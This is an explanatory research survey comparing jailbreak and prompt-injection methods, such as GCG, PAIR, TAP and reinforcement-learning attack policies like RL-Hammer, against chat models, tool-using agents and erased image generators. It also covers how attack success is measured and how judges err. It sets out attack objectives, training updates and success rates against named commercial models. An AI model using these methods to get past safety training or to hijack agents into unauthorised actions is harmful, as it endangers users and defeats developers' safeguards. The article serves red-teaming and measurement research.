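# Learned prompt-rewriting attacks on AI safety mechanisms, compared with searching for each attack prompt separately

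## Safety mechanisms, attack prompts and how success is counted

Developers use safety mechanisms to stop AI models from producing or doing certain things. They train chat models to refuse some requests, filter what goes into or comes out of a model, and remove an image generator's ability to draw a particular object or style. An attack prompt is text that gets past such a mechanism without changing the model. Looking for attack prompts in order to find weaknesses is called red teaming. One broad approach is per-instance optimisation, in which the attacker starts a new search for each request, image or task and stops when a prompt works. The other is to train a language model, typically by reinforcement learning (learning from scored attempts), to write an attack prompt for any request. The trained model is called an attack policy.

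Searching for each attack prompt separately takes new computation every time. Training a policy to write the prompts takes a lot of computation at the start, which is worthwhile only if the policy then produces working prompts with little computation, preferably for requests that were not in its training data. Spreading the initial computation over many later attacks is called amortisation. Any comparison of the two approaches relies on a count of successful attacks, which depends on the kind of model, what the attacker can see, how many attempts the attacker gets, and who or what decides whether an attempt worked.

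### Three settings

In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) define a jailbreak as a transformation of a request that the model would normally refuse into a prompt that gets the model to fulfil it. For example, a pupil might reword a request for an essay until a homework assistant that refuses to write whole essays writes one. The survey's test of success compares the model's answer with the original request, not the rewritten prompt, because rewriting can change the wording so much that it no longer shows what the attacker wanted. If the pupil's rewording produces a book review and no essay, the attack has failed, even though the assistant did not refuse.

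Xu and colleagues distinguish several kinds of safety mechanism for chat models: filters on the user's input, safety instructions in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), further training, interventions while the model generates its answer, and filters on the finished answer. The target model is the model under attack together with any mechanisms that protect it, so the same chat model with and without an output filter counts as two different targets.

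Prompt injection targets AI agents, which are language models that can call tools, for instance to read a mailbox or make a payment. The attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the morning's email, and one of the emails might tell the agent to accept a meeting invitation that the user has never seen. The injection succeeds if the agent accepts the invitation. These attacks are possible because language models operate directly on text and, as *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out, have no formal way to tell instructions from data. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the defences into three families. Filters remove suspicious text from what the agent reads, prompt-level defences mark outside text as untrusted or repeat the user's request, and system-level defences restrict what the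 agent may do.

For image generators, the relevant safety mechanism is concept erasure, in which the developer alters the generator so that it no longer produces a chosen object, style or kind of content. If Van Gogh's style has been erased, a request for a harbour in that style should produce a harbour in some other style. An attack succeeds if a different wording produces Van Gogh's style again. *ReLAPSe* (Kolton, Marzol and colleagues, 2026) uses such recoveries to test whether erasure has removed a concept or only made it unlikely to appear under ordinary prompts.

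Developers attack their own models in these ways before release, outside testers do so to check the developers' work, and real attackers do so for gain or mischief. A developer who wants to repair a fault may need only one clear example, but anyone claiming that one model is safer than another needs a success rate. Xu and colleagues suggest that outside red teaming, followed by repairs, is one reason some newer chat models resisted their attacks better than older ones. For agents, Ma and colleagues describe the realistic attacker as anyone who can post content that the agent might read and can pay for access to a strong language model. The published success rates come largely from academic and company researchers working with test sets, so they indicate what an attacker could do but are a poor record of actual attacks.

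### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access can see the target model's parameters, architecture and gradients. The gradients show how a small change in the input would alter the output. Developers have this access to their own models, and anyone has it to a model whose weights are public. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs.

There are several levels of access between these two. Some services return the probability that the model gave to each word, which an attacker can use to tell whether a failed prompt came close to working. Internal loss values, which measure the size of a model's errors, give the attacker a deeper level of access. The attack of Kolton and colleagues uses a measure of how well an image generator predicts the noise added to a picture of a concept that has been erased from the generator. The attack needs only this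 number and not the generator's gradients, but users of a finished image service never see the number.

Black-box attackers differ in how much feedback they get. A chat user whose attack fails can read the refusal. The attacker Ma and colleagues consider gets only a success signal. Someone who plants an injection that redirects payments can count the payments that arrive, but learns nothing about the times the agent ignored the injection.

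Both search and training need a score to improve against, so what they can do depends on the attacker's level of access. An attacker who sees probabilities or loss values can score two failed prompts differently and build on the better one, while an attacker who sees only whether each prompt succeeded has to score both as zero.

### Counting successes

The usual measure of success is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of cases in which the attack succeeds. A case might be one forbidden request, one picture to recover, or one pairing of a user's task with an attacker's goal. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that the name is misleading because the figure normally gives the share of goals the attacker met, not the share of attacks that worked. The two shares are equal when each goal gets one attempt, but they can differ under ASR@k,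 which counts a case as a success if any of k attempts succeeds. Each attempt run against the target model is a query, and attack effort is usually measured in queries.

Extra attempts raise ASR@k quickly. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, ten attempts all fail with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so ASR@10 is about 40%. In general, for k independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, ASR@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

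Chouldechova and colleagues show how badly this can distort a comparison. They went back to a published result in which one jailbreak method scored 89% against a Llama 2 chat model and a rival method scored 31%. The winner had drawn 392 answers for each request, and the loser one. A request with a mere 1% chance per answer would succeed at least once in 392 independent draws about 98% of the time. In an experiment of their own, they sent 160 plain requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no jailbreak at all and with the randomness of its answers turned up high. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests, although an earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests and model with one answer each. (Many of the 160 requests were hardly harmful to begin with, which is a separate fault in the measurement.)

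The formula for independent attempts rarely fits a whole test set, however, because some requests are much easier to get through than others. For 100 requests with an average success rate of 5% on the first attempt, ASR@10 is about 40% if every request has a 5% chance on each attempt, but only 5% if five requests always succeed and the other 95 never do. Success rates differ widely in practice. When Ma and colleagues ran a fixed injection against an undefended agent built on GPT-4o-mini, it worked in 87.5% of cases where the user had left the choice of action to outside content (as in "do everything on my to-do list"), compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in two groups of more precisely worded tasks.

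Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, account for these differences by assuming that the chance of success varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. For large N, the share of requests for which all N attempts have failed shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), where a small α means that many requests are very hard to break. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of under two percentage points, compared with about twelve for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

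Attempts can also affect one another. A search uses each failure to choose the next prompt, so its later attempts should do better than its first. Ten prompts from one attack policy may share patterns, and a filter that catches one of them may well catch the rest. On a commercial service, early failures can end the attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a 2026 audit of automated judges, left out proprietary models partly because its researchers found that harmful queries often led to suspended accounts.

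An ASR also needs a baseline, which is the success rate with no attack. Kolton and colleagues count a case as a success if any of several sampled prompts works, and their ASR includes cases where the original prompt already brings back the erased concept. With no attack, Van Gogh's style appeared in 2% of cases with one erasure method and 62% with another, so an attack that scores 90% has achieved much more against the first method.

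### Deciding whether an attempt worked

For erased concepts, an image classifier usually determines whether the concept appears in a picture, and the experimenter has to choose how strict the test is. The classifier ranked Van Gogh as the most likely style in 2% of the erased generator's pictures, the figure given above, and among the three most likely styles in 16%.

Chat answers are harder to sort. Researchers mostly leave the decision to a judge, a language model or specialised classifier that reads the request and the answer and returns a verdict. Judges miss some real successes and pass some failures as successes, and Chouldechova and colleagues write down what this does to the result. If a is the true success rate, the expected ASR is

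TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, attacks on two models truly succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The expected ASR is nevertheless 60% for one model and 46% for the other, because the judge leans towards "harmful" on the first model's answers and towards "harmless" on the second's.

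Researchers disagree about how often judges err. Xu and colleagues compared several judges with human labels. The best, made of several cooperating language models, reached an F1 score of 0.99 (the score combines missed and false detections, and 1 is perfect), and the much cheaper LlamaGuard classifier reached 0.90. However, *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected human labels for 6,642 answers and found that the four judges it tested did little better than chance on them.

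The choice of answers probably explains part of the gap. The audit gave people only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The audit is therefore a poor guide to how well judges perform on all answers, but it is directly relevant to reported attack success rates, which count flagged answers.

False positives also accumulate over repeated attempts, for the same reason that ASR@k rises with k. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of failed answers and sees 392 independent answers per request, it would record a success for 98% of the requests that the model never fulfilled. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a sampling method that can try up to 10,000 variants of a request had the highest ASR of the attacks before correction for the judge's errors and the lowest after it.

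Some judges give inconsistent verdicts on the same answer. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) found that ASR fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when an attack needed ten harmful verdicts out of ten, rather than just one, to count as a success. Removing the judge's randomness eliminated the drop, so the drop came from the judge's inconsistency, not the attacks. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the test set had only ten prompts, and a judge without randomness can still be consistently wrong. Judges can also miss successful attacks. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that small changes, such as in the style of an answer, could increase by up to 24 percentage points the share of harmful answers that a judge missed.

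Attack success can be measured more reliably for agents, because a program can check what they did. If the attacker wants the agent to send an email, the program checks whether the email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues used such checks in their benchmark, AgentDojo, because an injection strong enough to hijack the agent might also hijack a language model acting as judge. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a bank and a travel agency. Its first version combined 97 user tasks with a set of attacker goals to make 629 test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations.

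Even when the check is reliable, an attack may fail only because the agent is not capable enough to do what the attacker wants. AgentDojo can test for this by giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. In their 2024 tests, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a harder benchmark with the same design, containing 60 user tasks and 560 test cases in shopping, GitHub and daily life. Its tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. All of them require the agent to revise its plan along the way, while only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks do. Each task also includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before paying, so a defence that makes the agent ignore every outside instruction will prevent it from finishing the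 task.

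## Searching for one attack prompt at a time

Per-instance optimisation starts with a fixed request x and a fixed target model M. The attacker picks a score J(p; x, M) that measures how well a prompt p works for that request on that target, and then searches for

p* = argmax_p J(p; x, M),

the prompt with the highest score. The attacker keeps p* and discards everything else the search produced, including the failed prompts and any sign of why they failed. The next request gets a new search from the same starting point.

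The definition of per-instance optimisation does not depend on how the search works. In one of two set-ups, Kolton and colleagues train a language model with reinforcement learning to recover a single picture. This is still per-instance optimisation, because the trained model is used only for that picture.

The obvious way to score a prompt is by whether it succeeds. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) defines the goal as finding a prompt for which a judge, given the target's answer, returns 1 rather than 0. Since that score is the same for every failed prompt, most methods use a finer-grained one. The choice of score largely determines what access the attacker needs.

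### Raising the probability of a compliant opening

The best-known attack of this kind is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG leaves the harmful request as it is and adds a suffix of 20 tokens, the words, word fragments and symbols that a language model reads and writes. It then changes the suffix to reduce the loss

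L(p) = −log P(opening | x, p),

where the opening is a short phrase in which the model agrees to the request and restates it. The score J is simply −L. A model that has begun by agreeing will usually go on to give the answer.

Zou and colleagues considered using a complete harmful answer as the target text, but this would have required one exact wording when many would do, and it would have tied the suffix to one request. A single word of agreement was too general a target, because a suffix that told the model to ignore the question and tell a joke would also make "sure" a likely first word. Restating the request in the opening of the answer rules this out.

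Tokens are discrete, so the attacker cannot adjust a suffix by small amounts, and GCG instead uses the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would reduce the loss most at each position. It shortlists 256 tokens per position, draws 512 single-token replacements at random from these shortlists, computes the actual loss for each, keeps the best one and repeats this for 500 steps. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, picks one position first and compares replacements only there. With the same number of evaluations, AutoPrompt got Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, to produce a chosen harmful string in 25% of cases, compared with 88% for GCG.

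GCG needs white-box access to compute the gradients. Zou and colleagues ran a separate search for each of 100 harmful requests, and GCG succeeded on 99% of them with Vicuna-7B and 56% with a Llama 2 chat model. Chao and colleagues later measured 2% for GCG on the same Llama 2 model and 56% on a larger Vicuna. They used different requests and judged success with the LlamaGuard classifier, whereas Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt to comply, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

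Gradient-guided search has improved considerably since 2023. *Claudini* (2026) gave AI coding agents a library of more than 30 published attacks and had them write, test and revise new search algorithms. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The best new algorithm got the model to classify 80% of a held-out set of harmful requests as safe, compared with 48% for the best earlier method under the same limit on computation. Most of the gain came from recombining and tuning existing methods, and the agents did much worse without the library. The improved algorithm can be reused across requests, but each suffix still requires its own search.

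### Letting a language model revise the prompt

A second family uses a language model to write the prompts. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), developed by Chao and colleagues, an attacker model proposes a prompt, the target answers it and a judge scores the answer. If the attempt fails, the prompt, answer and score are added to the attacker's conversation, and the attacker assesses what went wrong before it writes a new version. The target receives each prompt without the earlier ones. PAIR needs only black-box access, and its prompts read like ordinary language.

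PAIR's standard set-up runs 30 conversations in parallel, each with at most three rounds, so it relies more on fresh starts than on long revision. On 100 harmful requests, it succeeded against Vicuna in 88% of cases, Gemini-Pro in 73%, GPT-4 in 48%, Llama 2 in 4% and Claude 2 in none. These models are all old now, but the spread shows how much one method's success rate can depend on the target.

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR into a branching search called TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning). In each round, the attacker model writes several variations of every prompt still in play. An evaluator model discards those that look unlikely to work, and the target answers the rest. If none succeeds, the prompts that the evaluator scored highest go forward to the next round.

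Mehrotra and colleagues tested branching and pruning separately. Without branching, when the search tried only one variation per round, success against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Without pruning, the success rate stayed within 12 percentage points of the full method's, but the search sent nearly twice as many queries to the target. Branching therefore accounts for most of the extra successes, and pruning mainly saves queries.

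Neither method updates the attacker model's weights. The model can use the target's earlier answers while they are in its conversation, but the conversation ends when the search does. Finding a way past GPT-4 therefore doesn't make the attacker model any better at handling the next request.

### Mutating the best candidate so far

Random search changes a prompt at random and keeps the change if the score improves. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) began with a hand-written template, added a suffix of 25 tokens and repeatedly changed a few neighbouring tokens at a random position. They kept a change if it made the target model more likely to begin its answer with a chosen word of agreement. The method requires the probability of that one output token, but no gradients.

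They reported 100% success on 50 harmful requests against several Llama models, GPT-4o and others, with GPT-4 as the judge. The search explains only part of this success, because they had adapted the template to some of the models by hand, and the template alone reached 100% against GPT-3.5 Turbo. They could not run the search on the Claude models because the models' probabilities were not available, so they had to use other attacks.

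Andriushchenko and colleagues often started the search for a difficult request from a suffix that had already worked on an easier one, instead of optimising each prompt independently. This raised the success rate and saved queries on many models, which suggests that a model has some of the same weaknesses across different requests. An attacker who starts from scratch each time would have to find those weaknesses again.

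Evolutionary search keeps a population of prompts. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts with reworded versions of a human-written jailbreak. The best prompts pass unchanged into the next generation, and the higher the others score, the more likely they are to become parents. The method swaps sentences between parents, and a language model rewords some of the offspring. The method also finds words that appear in high-scoring prompts and uses them to replace near-synonyms elsewhere.

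AutoDAN scores prompts with GCG's loss, so it needs the target's output probabilities, and Xu and colleagues class it as a white-box attack even though its search does not follow gradients. Unlike GCG, it produces readable prompts. GCG's suffixes look like gibberish, and a filter that blocks improbable text can catch them easily.

### Recovering a concept from an image generator

Attacks on concept erasure need a different score because an image generator does not open its answer with a phrase of agreement. Most of these generators are diffusion models, which learn to predict the random noise added to training pictures, using the captions as a guide. To make a new picture, a diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes the noise it predicts in many small steps.

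UnlearnDiffAtk, the attack that Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) present in *To Generate or Not?*, uses this prediction as its score. The attacker takes a target picture that shows the erased concept, adds noise ε to it and looks for the prompt p that minimises

E_{t,ε} ‖ε − ε_θ*(x_t | p)‖².

Here x_t is the target picture at noise level t, and ε_θ* is the noise the erased model predicts. The expression is the noise-prediction loss on the target picture, averaged over noise levels and random draws of noise. If a prompt helps the model predict the noise added to a Van Gogh painting, the model still connects those words with what is in the painting.

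Zhang and colleagues derived this loss by treating the generator as a classifier. If all prompts are equally likely beforehand, the prompt with the lowest prediction error is the most probable label for a picture. The attacker wants p to be the most probable label for the target picture, which in principle means comparing p with every other prompt. They replaced this comparison with an upper bound that has one term for p and one for the other prompts. The second term does not depend on p, so they could drop it and minimise the error for p alone.

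The attack needs white-box access because it uses gradients to choose three to five tokens to put before the original prompt. Against ESD, one of the more robust erasure methods tested, it raised the success rate for Van Gogh's style from 2% to 32% when counting only the classifier's top prediction, and from 16% to 76% when counting its top three. When the erased concept was churches, the success rate rose from 14% to 60%. Target pictures from a later version of Stable Diffusion worked about as well as those from the generator's own unerased version.

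P4D, the attack in *Prompting4Debugging* (2023), compares two models instead. It looks for a prompt p that minimises

‖ε_θ(z_t | c) − ε_θ*(z_t | p)‖²,

where z_t is a noisy picture, ε_θ is the prediction of the original generator and c is the prompt that the erasure was meant to disarm. In other words, the erased model given p should behave like the original model given c. P4D therefore needs both models. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, it recovered Van Gogh's style from ESD about as often as UnlearnDiffAtk (30% by the stricter measure) but took longer per prompt. *Prompting4Debugging* itself reports that about half of the prompts that existing safety mechanisms had handled could be turned into ones that got through. Kolton and colleagues group P4D with attacks that lack direct feedback from the image generator, but the loss above plainly depends on the erased generator's predictions.

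Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, search for attack prompts without using the target model. They take pairs of prompts that differ only in one concept, such as a violent and a peaceful version of the same scene, and pass them through a text encoder, which turns each prompt into a list of numbers. The average difference between the paired encodings represents the concept. They add this difference to the encoding of the request and use a genetic algorithm to find a string of tokens whose encoding is as close as possible to the sum.

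In the notation above, Ring-A-Bell's score depends on p and x but not on M, so the attacker can prepare prompts offline and try them on a commercial service afterwards. However, the search uses no feedback from the target model, so the attack works only if the erased model still associates the new wording with the concept. Hsu and colleagues report that it often does, with the success rate rising by more than 30% against most of the erasure methods they tested.

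Newer erasure methods have made these figures a poor guide to current defences. In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity 76% of the time from generators erased with ESD, and 65% of the time with a second method that already included adversarial prompts in its training. When they changed what the second method taught the generator to produce in place of the erased concept, its rate fell to about 6%.

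### When the attacker needs one exact action

A score for compliance suits jailbreaks because many answers can fulfil a harmful request, and a compliant opening makes all of them more likely. A prompt injection, however, usually has to make the agent call a specific tool with the right details. If the agent agrees to send an email but gets the recipient's address wrong, the attack fails even though the agent sounded compliant.

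*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, by Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, adapts two jailbreak searches, GCG and TAP, to prompt injection in AgentDojo. The researchers combined five user tasks with four attacker goals in each of AgentDojo's four environments, which gave 80 task pairs. They ran four independent searches for each pair, tried each resulting injection six times and counted successes with AgentDojo's own checks. The main targets were Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and GPT-5.

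On Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded in 44.6% of trials and GCG in 23.0%, although only GCG had access to the model's internals. TAP's success rate was highest in the Slack environment, at about 67%, but just stating the attacker's goal worked there about a quarter of the time. TAP succeeded in only 4.5% of trials against GPT-5. GPT-5 often responded with a request for more details instead of acting, and the attack then failed because the injection could not reply.

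The choice of target text for GCG illustrates the difficulty. The attacker wants the exact tool call, but it is long, and one wrong character can make it invalid. Hofer and colleagues therefore had GCG raise the probability of a sentence in which the agent agrees to carry out the action. In a smaller test, this worked better than targeting the tool call itself. The easier target gave the search a better signal, even though the agent could agree to the action and still not carry it out.

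TAP has a similar problem with its evaluator, a language model that scores how willing the agent seems to follow the injection. On Qwen3-4B, the evaluator labelled every real success correctly, but only 52.3% of the attempts it labelled as successes had passed AgentDojo's check. The search can therefore stop at an injection wrongly labelled a success, or build on one that never leads to a working attack.

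Forcing a model to output an exact string can be about as easy as getting it to comply. When Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes one case at a time on Llama 2, GCG produced exact harmful strings in 57% of cases and compliant answers in 56%. In the exact-string test, though, the attacker controlled the whole user message, and the strings averaged only 16 tokens. A prompt injection attacker controls only one passage in a long context that also contains the user's real task.

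Hofer and colleagues also tested how much GCG gained from its gradients. They replaced the gradient-based shortlist with randomly chosen tokens and left the rest of the method unchanged. On Qwen3-4B, in the Slack and Workspace environments, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the standard version about 25%. Random choice did at least as well, but the experiment covered only one small model and half of the environments. Both versions still used the model's probabilities to decide which changes to keep, so the experiment tested gradients only as a way to propose changes.

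GCG's weak results on AgentDojo could come from its age as an optimiser, from the task, or from both, so they don't show that gradients are useless for prompt injection in general. The algorithms in *Claudini* also use white-box access, and the best of them succeeded in every test against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injections, where the best earlier method reached 82%. But that test only required the model to output a single fixed word, which is much easier to express as a loss than a series of correct tool calls.

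TAP's results also depended on the attacker model. When GPT-5 wrote the injections instead of the smaller GPT-5-mini, the success rate rose from 36.6% to 44.6% against Qwen3-4B and from 2.8% to 4.5% against GPT-5. Attacker models sometimes refused the task because of their own safety training. In a few cases, the attacker wrote a correctly formatted injection that warned the target not to trust it. A low success rate for this kind of search may therefore be due to the attacker model's limited ability or safety training rather than a strong defence.

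### One prompt for many requests

An attacker can also run one search over many requests together. The result is a universal prompt,

p_univ = argmax_p Σ_i J(p; x_i, M),

where the x_i are the requests used in the search. The attacker then attaches the same text to every new request. Zou and colleagues built such a suffix from 25 harmful requests, adding each one only after the suffix worked on those before it. On 100 requests that had played no part in the search, the suffix succeeded 98% of the time with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama 2.

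The Llama 2 result is surprising because one would expect a suffix made for a single request to do better on that request than one made for 25 others. Separate searches had reached only 56%, though on a different set of 100 requests. Hofer and colleagues found no advantage for separate searches either. Their universal injections, built from 18 task pairs, succeeded in 45.2% of trials with TAP and 24.1% with GCG on Qwen3-4B, slightly more than the injections made for each pair. The researchers suggest that searching over several tasks helps avoid dead ends, where better prompts exist but no small change improves the score on one task.

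Against GPT-5, universal and task-specific TAP attacks had almost the same success rate per trial, but the universal attacks succeeded at least once on 30% of task pairs, compared with about 14% for the task-specific attacks. The universal search depended far more on the quality of the attacker model. With GPT-5-mini as the attacker, the universal search had a success rate of only 10.7% on Qwen3-4B. Writing one text that works across many tasks seems to take more skill than fitting a text to a single task, where the attacker can keep adjusting to the details.

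A universal prompt is found in one search and reused on many requests, much as an attack policy is trained once and reused. Unlike a policy, it does not adapt to each request, and a defender who has seen it once can block it by string matching. It is still a demanding baseline for a learned attacker. If a trained policy does no better on new requests than a single fixed text, writing a different prompt for each request has added little to the success rate.

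## Training a model to rewrite prompts

To build an attack policy, the attacker adjusts the weights of a language model instead of the words of a prompt.

### What training optimises

Write π_θ(p | x) for the probability that a policy with weights θ produces the prompt p when given the request x. The policy writes one token at a time, so this is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in p, each conditioned on x and on the tokens before it. With the same score J as in per-instance optimisation, training looks for

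θ* = argmax_θ E_{x∼D} E_{p∼π_θ(·|x)} [J(p; x, M)].

These weights give the highest average score over requests from a distribution D and prompts from the policy. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward. Per-instance optimisation produces one text, p*, for a fixed x, whereas training produces a model that the attacker can run on requests outside the training set.

*AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) sets out three problems: finding the best suffix for one request, the best single suffix for a set of requests, and the best model for producing suffixes. It calls the last amortised optimisation. A universal suffix is the special case in which the model produces the same suffix for every request. The best possible model therefore does at least as well on the training requests as the best universal suffix, but training may not find it.

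The objective is an average, so a policy that succeeds half the time on every request scores the same as one that always succeeds on half the requests and never on the rest. But the first policy has a much higher ASR@10.

An attacker cannot simply differentiate J with respect to θ, because a prompt is a string of discrete tokens and a black-box target returns only its output. Reinforcement learning gets around this by sampling prompts, using the identity

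∇_θ E[J(p; x, M)] = E[J(p; x, M) ∇_θ log π_θ(p | x)].

The gradient on the right involves only the attacker's own model. The attacker needs only the target's outputs for scoring, so black-box access is enough. In practice, the attacker samples prompts, scores them and makes high-scoring prompts more likely.

### One GRPO update

Raw scores give a noisy training signal. If a request is so easy that every prompt works, all the sampled prompts become more likely, although none is better than the others. Most methods therefore subtract a baseline, the estimated score for that request, from each raw score. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for language models, trains a second model to predict this baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics, instead uses the average score of several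 outputs for the same input. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO saves the memory that the second model would occupy, but researchers often run it with far more samples per input.

For an attack policy, the input is a request. The policy writes a group of G prompts for it, the attacker runs each against the target, and the attempts earn rewards r_1 to r_G. The advantage of prompt i is

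A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r).

Suppose that two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each success has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, about +1.73, and each failure −0.25/0.43, about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the two successful prompts and lowers that of the six failures, with each success weighted three times as heavily as each failure. If only one of the eight succeeded, it would get an advantage of about +2.65. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the policy learns nothing from the group.

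The policy then takes a step that increases

(1/G) Σ_i (1/|p_i|) Σ_t min(γ_{i,t} A_i, clip(γ_{i,t}, 1−ε, 1+ε) A_i) − β D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

Here |p_i| is the number of tokens in prompt i, and γ_{i,t} is the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the policy sampled it. For a successful prompt, training should raise this ratio, but the clip removes any gain from raising it beyond 1+ε. This limits how much one lucky group can change the policy. The last term penalises the policy for moving away from π_ref, which is normally the model before training.

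Every token in a prompt gets the same advantage, including tokens that didn't help the attack succeed, so a single group cannot show which words mattered. The model learns useful phrasing only over many groups, because that phrasing appears more often in successful prompts than in failed ones.

As a side effect of dividing by the standard deviation, GRPO gives relatively more weight to requests on which the policy nearly always fails and, by symmetry, to those on which it nearly always succeeds. In a group with four successes out of eight, the successes have a total advantage of 2 without the division and 4 with it. In a group with one success out of eight, the totals are 0.875 and 2.65.

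### From test questions to rewritten requests

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) used reinforcement learning for automated red teaming before GRPO existed. It trained an attacker model using advantage actor-critic, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. A classifier of harmful content supplied the reward. The attacker wrote test cases from scratch instead of rewriting a given request, so it learned a distribution π(p) that does not depend on a request x.

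This attacker was prone to mode collapse, repeating variations on a few patterns that worked, as *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) points out. This happened because the objective, expected reward, has no term for variety, so a policy that repeats one reliable attack can score as well as one that uses fifty. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) added a reward for novelty. Its attackers covered a wider range of test cases than earlier methods and were at least as effective.

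Someone looking for unknown faults needs more varied prompts than an attacker with a particular goal, who may be satisfied with a policy that wraps every request in the same successful text.

### RL-Hammer

*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) gives probably the clearest example of an attack policy. Its method, RL-Hammer, trains a model to turn an attacker's goal, such as having an agent unlock the user's front door, into a prompt injection. The policy starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open chat model. It writes eight injections for each goal, and the researchers place each one in the output of a tool that the target agent reads. A program then assigns a reward of 1 if the agent calls the right tool with the right details, and 0 otherwise. RL-Hammer doesn't need the target's gradients, its output probabilities, or a set of successful attacks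 to start from.

Standard GRPO reached a success rate of about 60% against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but it stayed near zero against commercial models and models with injection defences, where successes were too rare to learn from. Wen and colleagues therefore trained the policy against an easy target and a well-defended one at the same time, with partial reward for succeeding against only one. They also removed the penalty for drifting from the starting model. This penalty helps a model keep general abilities that an attacker does not need, and even a small penalty lowered the reward reached in training. The policy also had to mark the beginning and end of each injection to earn any reward, because without this rule its outputs became very long and repetitive.

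The main tests used InjecAgent, a benchmark in which the agent has only two tools, the one the user needs and the one the attacker wants it to use. Wen and colleagues trained on 310 cases and tested on 100 others. The table compares policies trained against each target with the original Llama model, which was asked to write injections without any training.

| Target | Success before training | Success after training |
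|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25% | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 83% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0% | 77% |

The untrained model's rewrites were no better than simply stating the goal, which worked 31% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and never on GPT-4o, so the gains came from training. The policy used against GPT-5, then two months old, was also trained against GPT-5-mini. Wen and colleagues write that RL-Hammer reached at least 80% on every target, but their figures for GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet are lower. With 100 test cases, sampling error alone is about nine percentage points either way for a figure such as 72%.

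An agent with two tools is close to a worst case for the defender. On AgentDojo, where the agent can use every tool in the environment, RL-Hammer succeeded in 51% of cases with GPT-4o and 26% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 21% and 12% for the best hand-written template. The agents carried out the attacker's goal only 63% and 40% of the time even when it was given as an ordinary user request, so RL-Hammer achieved most of what was possible with these agents.

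The method also works for jailbreaks. On held-out requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, it succeeded 99% of the time against GPT-4o and 97% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a classifier. Jailbreak-R1, an earlier attacker trained by reinforcement learning on a curated set of starting examples, reached 47% and 3% even with ten attempts per request.

Wen and colleagues found that training often settled on one pattern for all goals, so these success rates do not show that the policy adapts its prompts to each goal. In one run, the policy left the goal unchanged and put the same sentences before and after it. They point out that an attacker could then discard the policy and keep the sentences. In such cases, reinforcement learning has found a universal prompt. Different training runs settled on different patterns, so the method can find several attacks even though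 each policy tends to produce only one.

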